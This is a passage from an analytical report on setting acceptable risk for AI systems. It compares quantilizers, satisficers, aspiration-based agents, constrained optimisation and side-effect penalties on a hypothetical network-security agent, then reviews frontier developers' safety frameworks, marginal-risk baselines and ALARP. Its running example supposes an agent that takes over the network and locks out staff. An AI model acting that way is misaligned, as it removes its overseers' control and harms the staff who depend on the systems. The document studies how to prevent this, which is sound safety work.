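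Another experiment used a filter that rejected every candidate the checker predicted to be unsafe, and took no action if none remained. The number of decisions in which the filter let an unsafe action through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more dangerous actions that the checker wrongly passes, so the search still needs a limit even with a strict filter.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. In the harmful case, quality rises and then falls while the checker's score keeps rising. They also give a method for finding the turning point, but it needs examples with both true scores and checker scores, and a company has few of these for rare disasters.

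An agent gets some protection if it chooses at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top candidate. For one kind of checker error, Khattar and colleagues found that this reduced violations from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent and raised safe completion of the tasks from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent. No single setting worked best for every error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers. In the network, this would lower C's score because administrators rarely choose it.

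Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers as unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not just the dangerous part. In the network example, the breach risk at *q* = 0.85 is 0.75 per cent, 15 times what C would achieve. That is a good trade-off if 0.75 per cent is tolerable, but a poor one for a task that ordinary human methods cannot do well enough.

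### Aspirations

An aspiration is a target range for an outcome, which an agent tries to land within rather than exceed. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an algorithm for pursuing several aspirations at once. The user names the quantities that matter and sets an acceptable range for the expected total of each.

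The method can handle events by assigning a value of 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, since the expected value is then the event's probability. The target range for that probability runs from some minimum up to 1 for a wanted event, and from 0 up to some maximum for an unwanted one. For example, the company could ask for a 95 to 100 per cent probability that the staff keep control, and a 0 to 1 per cent probability of a breach.

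Because these ranges apply to averages, the agent could meet both targets and still take over the network one time in twenty. If it chose A 95 per cent of the time and C 5 per cent, the staff would keep control with 95 per cent probability and the breach risk would be 0.76 per cent. A requirement that the staff always control 95 per cent of the systems, rather than have a 95 per cent probability of control, would rule out C.

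With a single quantity, the algorithm picks one action freely and adds just enough of another to bring the average into range. Suppose the company sets an exact target of a 0.9 per cent breach risk. A is too safe at 0.8 per cent, so the agent has to mix it with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability of doing nothing:

0.8(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 0.9, so *p* = 0.1/4.2, or about 2.4 per cent

The agent would deliberately leave the network unprotected 2.4 per cent of the time. This would save about £1,200 in costs but add £20,000 to the expected loss.

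A range of 0 to 1 per cent avoids this absurdity, because A already falls inside it. But C does too, and raising the bottom of the range to 0.5 per cent would not exclude it, because the agent could mix C with doing nothing. If it took over the network 91 per cent of the time and left it unprotected the other 9 per cent, the average risk would be 0.5 per cent.

Safety therefore depends on how the agent makes its free choice. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that have few side effects or resemble a default way of working, and avoiding situations from which a malfunction could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising even these criteria, and suggest that the agent choose at random, weighted towards actions that score well on them.

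### How a satisficer becomes an aspiration-based agent

An agent told to achieve at least a certain result starts out as a satisficer, because its range of acceptable results extends up to the best one possible. At each step of the algorithm, the agent shifts and shrinks this range to fit the new situation, so the top of the range can fall below the best result available.

For example, suppose the agent's goal is at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping intruders out, and next week is equally likely to be quiet or to bring an attack. In a quiet week it could achieve anything from 90 to 99 per cent. In an attack it could achieve anything from 50 to 99.9 per cent, but only a takeover would reach 99.9. The algorithm sets a target range of about 97.6 to 99 per cent for the quiet week and 93.9 to 98.4 per cent for the attack. The average stays above 95 per cent, but a takeover alone would now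 exceed the target range during an attack. The agent could still stay within the range by mixing a takeover with something less effective.

This works only if more than one option meets the target. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, point out that a target set between the best and second-best options turns satisficing into optimising. A breach threshold of 0.1 per cent would make the network agent an optimiser, because only C meets it. Giving up maximisation also doesn't remove every motive to gain power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that mathematical results on power-seeking extend to some agents that don't maximise.

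Dima and colleagues' algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of situations, known probabilities and no way to return to an earlier situation. The target must be achievable from the start. The network agent would lack such a model if attackers changed their methods. The researchers think the agent could learn what it needs by trial and error, but they report only preliminary results for a single quantity.

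### An ordinary task with a ceiling on harm

Quantilizers and aspirations can still leave the agent with the job of preventing breaches. Constrained optimisation gives it an ordinary job and makes safety a limit on how it does that job. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out the standard form:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the ceiling. If the harm is a single event that counts as 1, its expected value is again the probability of that event. Suppose the agent must run the network as cheaply as possible while keeping the breach risk at or below 1 per cent. A is the cheapest single option that meets this limit. The agent gains nothing by reducing the risk further, so it no longer has a reason to prefer C for its very low breach risk.

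However, an optimiser will take all the risk the ceiling allows. According to the survey, an agent sometimes has to mix actions to meet its limits exactly. The cheapest mixture here is choosing A 95.2 per cent of the time and doing nothing the other 4.8 per cent, which gives a risk of exactly 1 per cent. Compared with always choosing A, this saves £2,400 but adds £40,000 to the expected loss. Adding the expected loss to the agent's costs would end the mixing, but C would again be the preferred option, as it was under the cost test. Requiring the agent to choose a single option would be better.

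A stricter ceiling can make the agent more dangerous. If the ceiling is 0.6 per cent, A no longer qualifies, and the agent chooses C, taking over the network, because it costs £250,000 less than B. The company therefore needs to forbid C or set a separate ceiling on the staff's loss of control.

Training methods usually enforce a ceiling on harm by putting a price on harm, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises its reward minus the price times the harm. The price rises when harm exceeds the ceiling and falls when harm is below it. With a 1 per cent ceiling, the price in the network settles at about £11,900 per percentage point of breach risk, because moving from nothing to A costs £50,000 and removes 4.2 points. That is far below the expected loss of £200,000 from each percentage point. The ceiling therefore works like a limit of tolerability, but without the cost test that British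 companies also face below that limit.

### When the ceiling cannot be met

After a new flaw was discovered, the network's lowest available risk was 1.2 per cent, under option C. No option or mixture of options then meets a 1 per cent ceiling, so the mathematical problem has no solution. A training method that adjusts the penalty on harm will keep raising it, because the risk is always above the ceiling. The agent moves to C, and the penalty keeps rising until the agent becomes a harm minimiser, with nothing except harm affecting its choices.

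Satisficers have a similar problem. In the model that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi study, an agent with no satisfactory option favours the options it has tried least. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that the agent's exploration doesn't settle if the level it counts as satisfactory is too high. On a live network, such an agent could keep experimenting with untested security measures indefinitely.

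The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends runtime monitoring and conservative fallback policies for deployed systems. It also mentions slack variables, which let an agent exceed a limit by a measured amount. This is a formal version of letting the manager accept a higher risk for a week. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its safety limit achievable by assuming that the agent starts with known policies that meet the limit with a margin. A company could require such policies before switching an agent on, although a new flaw might later remove the margin.

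An agent that meets the ceiling today may be unable to meet it tomorrow. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes situations that satisfy a limit now from those in which the agent's policy will keep satisfying it. An agent that postpones repairs until January, for example, meets its limit now but will not keep meeting it.

Bringing harm back below a ceiling can also be disruptive. According to *CSPO* (2026), standard adjustments to the penalty for harm may overshoot and oscillate when an agent starts above the ceiling. The network agent, for example, might lock staff out, let them back in and lock them out again. *CSPO* proposes scaling each correction by how sensitive the harm is to a change in the agent's policy.

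An agent can cause harm while learning to stay within a limit, because penalty-based methods do not guarantee that it does so during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) calculates how much more practice an agent needs to learn a policy that never exceeds its limit than one that may exceed it slightly. Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the number of practice runs grows by a factor of *H*²/*ζ*², where *H* is the number of steps in a run and *ζ* measures how much room the limit leaves. For ten steps and *ζ* = 0.5, the factor is 400, and halving *ζ* makes it 1,600. The agent would have to do this practice on a simulated network, because practicing on a real one could cause real breaches.

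### Charging for side effects

Another approach makes the agent pay for changing things that its task does not require it to change. The method called attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could achieve it after an action with how well it could after a baseline action, such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula:

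penalty = sum over all goals of |attainable score after the action − attainable score after the baseline|

The agent then divides the penalty by a scaling factor and maximises its reward minus *λ* times the result. *λ* sets how heavily side effects count against the reward. Taking over a network would make almost any goal easier for the agent to achieve, so C should receive a large penalty even if nobody listed takeovers as a danger.

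Suppose the scaled penalties are 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 3 for C, and the agent multiplies each penalty by a price *λ* and adds the result to the option's cost plus expected loss. Before the penalty, C is £50,000 better than A. Its penalty is 2.9 units larger, so any price above about £17,000 a unit makes A the better choice. Above £7.9 million, even A's small penalty outweighs its benefit and the agent does nothing. The range between these two prices is wide, but it changes with the stakes. If a breach would cost £200 million, C remains the best option until the price reaches about £442,000.

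The penalty belongs on the cost side of an ALARP calculation, with the money, time and trouble that a measure demands. It adds losses that a company's accounts would miss, such as the staff's loss of control. But ALARP's disproportion factor favours safety measures, while *λ* favours leaving things alone, so a company that uses both has to choose their values together. With a disproportion factor of 3, the price needed to prevent the takeover rises from £17,000 to about £121,000. The penalty also applies to both improvements and damage, whereas an ALARP calculation subtracts any money that a measure saves.

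The choice of baseline matters as much as the value of *λ*. If the baseline is doing nothing, a very high *λ* would push the agent towards doing nothing, which is the most dangerous option in the network. The company could instead use A or a call to a manager as the baseline.

### Who sets the prices

British companies take the value of preventing a death from the government and the disproportion factor from regulators' guidance, but nobody publishes a monetary value for the disruption caused by locking accountants out of their files. Senior managers should set that value after consulting the people who would lose access. The agent should not set it, just as it should not estimate its own risk. The security team is also a poor choice, because it gets the credit for preventing breaches while other staff put up with the restrictions.

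Overman and Bayati would have the company choose an acceptable rate of harmful outcomes, *α*, and let experience determine the price:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. With *α* at 1 per cent and *η* at £100,000, a harmful outcome with a loss of 1 raises the price by £99,000, and each harmless one lowers it by £1,000. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. Managers may also find a rate easier to discuss than a price.

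This method suits frequent, minor harms much better than a takeover. The penalty on harm rises only after something has gone wrong, and it falls during long periods without harm even if the danger has not changed. The guarantee also requires that enough caution eventually brings harm down to the target. If the harm is a breach and the cautious option is to do nothing, the risk stays at 5 per cent, and no penalty can bring it down to a target of 1 per cent.

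*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids weighing impact against the agent's task by ranking low impact above the task. A high-impact option could then never be justified when a lower-impact one was available, however much was at stake. Applied directly to the network, though, this ranking would rule out even A, because installing an update changes more than doing nothing. People would have to set another threshold for which changes are too small to count.

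A charge for resources is simpler, because the company can measure the money, computing time and number of accounts an agent uses. In the network, charging the agent more than £1.50 for every £1 it spends makes A better than C, and charging more than £16.80 makes it do nothing. The charge works only because the takeover happens to cost more than A. If the agent could take over by changing one master password, the charge would favour the takeover.

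### Comparing the rules

If the company knows it doesn't want C, banning it is safer than any of these designs. These designs are more useful for harms that nobody has thought of. A quantilizer protects against the widest range of such harms, as long as trusted people rarely cause them and the company keeps *q* large. The company can also combine it with a ban on known dangers and a ceiling on breach risk.

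| Rule | What someone needs to know | Choice in the network | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise risk | How the options rank by risk | C | It has no stopping point |
| Satisfice | Each option's risk, and an acceptable level | A, B or C | Harmful options can also meet the level |
| Quantilize, *q* = 0.1 | How often trusted people take each action | B 99%, C 1% | Many or linked decisions, a faulty trusted distribution, or hidden benefits |
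| Aspire to a range | A full model of the environment, and an achievable range | Mixtures that can include C | The agent can meet an average target with occasional extreme actions |
| Do an ordinary task under a ceiling | Each option's risk, the ceiling, and a fallback | A, if the agent must choose one option | A strict ceiling can favour C, and an impossible one can create a minimiser |
| Pay for side effects | A baseline, a measure of change, and a price | A, at prices from £17,000 to £7.9 million | Too low a price allows C, and too high a price leads to inaction |
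| Pay for resources | What each option uses, and a price | A, at charges of £1.50 to £16.80 per £1 | A takeover may be cheap |

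## Setting acceptable risk for advanced AI models

A company that gives an AI agent a risk threshold relies on a developer's earlier judgement that the underlying model was safe enough to release. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, make such judgements when they decide whether to start a large training run or put a new model into use. The possible harms include cyberattacks on essential services, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable, but they did not specify what the thresholds would measure.

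### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed borrowing risk thresholds from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, when little research existed on such thresholds for AI. The paper compared them with two measures already in use.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation used in training | 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law classes a model as a systemic risk | Picking out models for closer scrutiny |
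| Capability | What the model can do | Giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Triggering set safeguards, or a pause |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | A maximum increase in the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people | Helping to set capability thresholds |

Developers can test a model's capabilities before release, but capability is only a proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it or if society is less prepared for attacks. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, as HSE's limits do. It also puts different dangers on one scale. A developer that sets its capability thresholds for hacking and biology separately might tolerate 100 times more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

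Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The limit also gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

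Koessler and colleagues propose that developers start from an acceptable level of risk. Developers then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and use it to work back to the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose a developer decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack (all the figures in this example are invented). Its risk model is:

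added risk = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × increase in each attempt's chance of success

If experts expect one attempt every five years and the model has no safeguards, it may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, because 0.2 × 1 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. With safeguards that stop 95 per cent of attempts to use the model, the maximum increase is 1 percentage point. This gives the developer two capability thresholds. A model that adds more than 0.05 percentage points needs the safeguards, and one that adds more than 1 percentage point needs stronger safeguards. The developer would still have to find test results that correspond to those increases.

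The limit has to match the range of dangers it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A limit for biological attacks alone should likewise be lower than a limit for every kind of attack. The period matters too, because a one-year limit fits a company's planning, but a group might take several years to build a weapon with the model's help.

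The probability estimates are the weakest part of the method. If all three in the example were ten times too low, the added risk would be 1 in 10 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. Developers have few past incidents to learn from, so they depend on modelling and expert judgement. Knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attempt an attack.

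For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. That is sensible when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but it gives up some of the protection against self-serving judgement, because a company that may overrule its threshold can still decide after the event that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also suggest requiring a regulator's permission to go ahead once the estimate exceeds the threshold, which would reduce this problem.

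### What developers have committed to

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

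All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13. The most common fault was to describe the severity of a harm without its probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and xAI defined it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Neither gave a number for the acceptable chance of such an event, which is the frequency (F) that an F–N curve plots against the number of deaths (N).

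The frameworks were also vague about safeguards. No company set a measurable standard for preventing misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to trick the model that succeed. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. Four companies shared the highest score on halting work when safeguards fall short, which was 50 per cent.

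These scores rate documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The researchers checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process worked. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. These limits affect the finding on risk tolerance less, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a number it has never published.

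Revisions have loosened some commitments. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is more exact, requiring a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026 after the scoring had ended, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. A pause serves the same purpose as the fallback that the network agent needed when no approved measure met its threshold. Without one, a developer that cannot make a model safe enough has no set point at which it must stop.

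The law can give developers a reason to keep their risk limits vague. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. It is easier to show that a company exceeded an exact limit than that it broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under the code's fourth commitment, a developer that signs must specify criteria for accepting risk, determine whether the model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model.

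The developer must also leave a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the margin has to allow for abilities the model gains after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that people bypass. In the earlier illustration, a developer that thought its tests might miss half of the model's effect would lower its second threshold from 1 percentage point to 0.5. The paper also reports that developers often leave out such margins. Ziosi, like Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the code.

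The code lets developers express risk in several ways, including a label such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. This helps when harms are hard to measure, but it makes developers difficult to compare. If one accepts any "moderate" risk and another accepts up to a 1 per cent chance of €1 billion in damage, an outsider cannot tell which is stricter. The code also requires developers to have a stopping rule but lets them write it themselves. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level of risk for AI, for much the same reason that Layfield wanted Britain's nuclear limits to be based on public opinion.

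Developers also tend to accept risks one at a time, which can miss the total risk, just as assessing a chemical works tank by tank can. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often omitted how to judge the total or left it implicit. Adding up harms as different as cyberattacks and lost privacy is hard, but a developer could at least add up the chances of events that would kill large numbers of people.

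### Measuring risk against a rival's model

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at some baseline, such as a world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Koessler and colleagues generally favour marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

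There is a good argument for taking rivals into account. If a competitor already offers the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, a safeguard on one company's model may only send attackers to the competitor. The safeguard would then cost money without reducing risk, so an ordinary ALARP test would not require it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

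But a baseline set by competitors' latest models can let the total risk grow without limit. Suppose two companies each allow a new model to carry a yearly chance of catastrophe up to 1 in 10,000 higher than that of the other's latest model. If they release models in turn and each uses its full allowance, that chance rises by 1 in 10,000 with every release.

| Releases | Increase over the rival's latest model | Increase since the first comparison |
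|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Every release passes, but the second would have failed if both companies had kept the original baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers call this gradual, unnoticed rise in risk a "boiling frog" dynamic. They compare marginal risk with a rule in European transport that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Because that rule permits no increase in risk, risk cannot build up over repeated comparisons.

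The same reasoning can stop both companies from adding a safeguard that would work if they both had it. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 while either model lacks the safeguard, and 1 in 10,000 once both have it. While neither has it, each company can correctly say that adding it alone would make no difference. A regulator that tested the two safeguards together would find that they remove nine-tenths of the risk.

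Several frameworks contain comparisons of this kind. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had similar capabilities without equivalent protection. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a second model with the same ability could fall outside it. Google DeepMind added a provision on competitors in version 3.0 of its framework.

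A regulator could still use marginal risk to estimate how much risk each model adds, but fix the baseline at a set date and cap the total across developers. Each developer would then have a share of a risk budget, and one developer's carelessness would leave less of it for everyone instead of allowing everyone to take more risk.

### When the harm could be human extinction

Even with a cap on total risk, developers must decide how much to spend on reducing risk below it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) urge AI developers to learn more from established safety engineering, which measures risk by combining probability with severity. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that ALARP eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may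 deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

They give no figures, but the cost test described earlier can provide some. At £2 million a life, preventing the deaths of 8 billion people is worth £16 quadrillion.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Value of the reduction | Most a developer must spend at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.6 trillion | £16 trillion |
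| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | £160,000 |

The £16 billion is what the world would pay if each person gave £2 to lower their own risk of death by one in a million. It is only a starting point, because many people could not afford £2 and the figure leaves out future generations. But with any finite value, the cost test eventually allows a developer to stop reducing risk.

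Nobody can estimate the small changes in extinction risk that determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost. A £1 billion safeguard is clearly worth buying if it removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and clearly too expensive if it removes a one-in-a-billion chance, but engineers have no records they could use to tell the two cases apart.

If the severity is infinite, the developer can never stop reducing risk under this test. Any reduction in probability, however small, has infinite value, so no cost can be disproportionate to it. A factor of 10 makes no difference, because ten times infinity is still infinity. The developer can't use the test to set priorities either, since removing a 1 in 10 chance and removing a 1 in a trillion chance have the same infinite value. If delaying a release might also raise the risk, for example by giving the lead to a more careless rival, releasing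 and delaying both carry an infinite expected loss, and the developer can't use the test to choose between them.

ALARP therefore helps only someone who already treats extinction as finitely bad. British regulators mostly apply ALARP through good practice and judgement, without putting a price on the harm, and Feakins and colleagues could point to this in reply. But good practice takes time to develop, and they note that frontier AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

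Developers must instead rely mainly on an upper limit on the probability of extinction to decide when not to proceed. Such a limit doesn't require putting a monetary value on extinction. However, HSE's existing limits imply very different figures. An event that kills everyone gives each person the same risk of death, so the individual limit for the public would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year. Extending HSE's limit for societal risk from 50 deaths to 8 billion would permit a chance of about 1 in 800 billion. HSE designed neither limit for this purpose. The first is alarmingly loose, and nobody could show that a model met the second. An elected government would have to choose a figure between them and defend it in public.

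Below that limit, a regulator could rank safeguards by how much they reduce the probability of extinction per pound, and require developers to fund them in that order until they had spent a budget fixed in advance. The size of the budget would be a political choice. Since estimates of extinction risk are so poor, the regulator would mostly apply the limit through capability thresholds. Before training or releasing a model above a threshold, a developer would need specified safeguards with a margin for error, and it would have to stop if they did not work.

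### Using ALARP for a weld inspection model

The cost test is far more useful when the possible harm is limited and engineers can count a model's mistakes. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, HSE and several universities tried it on a model that examines X-ray images of welds (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*). They compared three ways of checking a weld. An inspector could examine every image for £350, the model could do all the work, or an inspector could check only the images in which the model flagged a crack or a lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not fill the joint.

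They tested the model on 246 images and combined its error rates with invented costs for repairs and failures. The table gives each method's expected cost per image, including repairs.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Model, with an inspector checking serious alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
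| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

In the last row, the model recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration, but it could still miss the next one. The researchers' statistical method gives a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model will classify such a weld as sound. An undetected fault of this kind costs about £97,500 on average, so this risk adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost.

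The best method depends on what share of the welds are sound. Suppose a project has 1,000 welds and the three defects are equally common. If 90 per cent of the welds are sound, inspectors would cost £500,000 in total and the combined method about £391,000. If only 80 per cent are sound, inspectors would cost £650,000 and the combined method about £738,000. The two methods cost the same when about 84.5 per cent are sound.

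Where the combined method beats inspectors, it does so by avoiding the £350 inspection fee for most sound welds. It also prevents some of the needless repairs that would result from using the model alone. But it gives no extra protection against the most dangerous mistake, passing a defective weld, because inspectors don't check the welds that the model passes. The researchers assume that inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic but sets the hardest test for the model.

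Di Francesco and colleagues then estimate the value of testing the model further. More evidence has value only if it might change which method the company chooses. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, they calculate that removing all uncertainty about the model's reliability would be worth £5,107. Real tests leave some uncertainty, so a company should pay less than that for them. For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing, because the company would choose the combined method whatever the result.

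The researchers treat the model's risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test with a disproportion factor of 1, and British law requires more. If every defect were a lack of penetration, the combined method would be cheaper than inspectors whenever more than 83 per cent of the welds were sound. A factor of 3, which counts the cost of failures three times, raises that figure to 94 per cent. On a project where 90 per cent of the welds are sound, the researchers' test would therefore favour the model, while a factor of 3 would require an inspector to check every weld.
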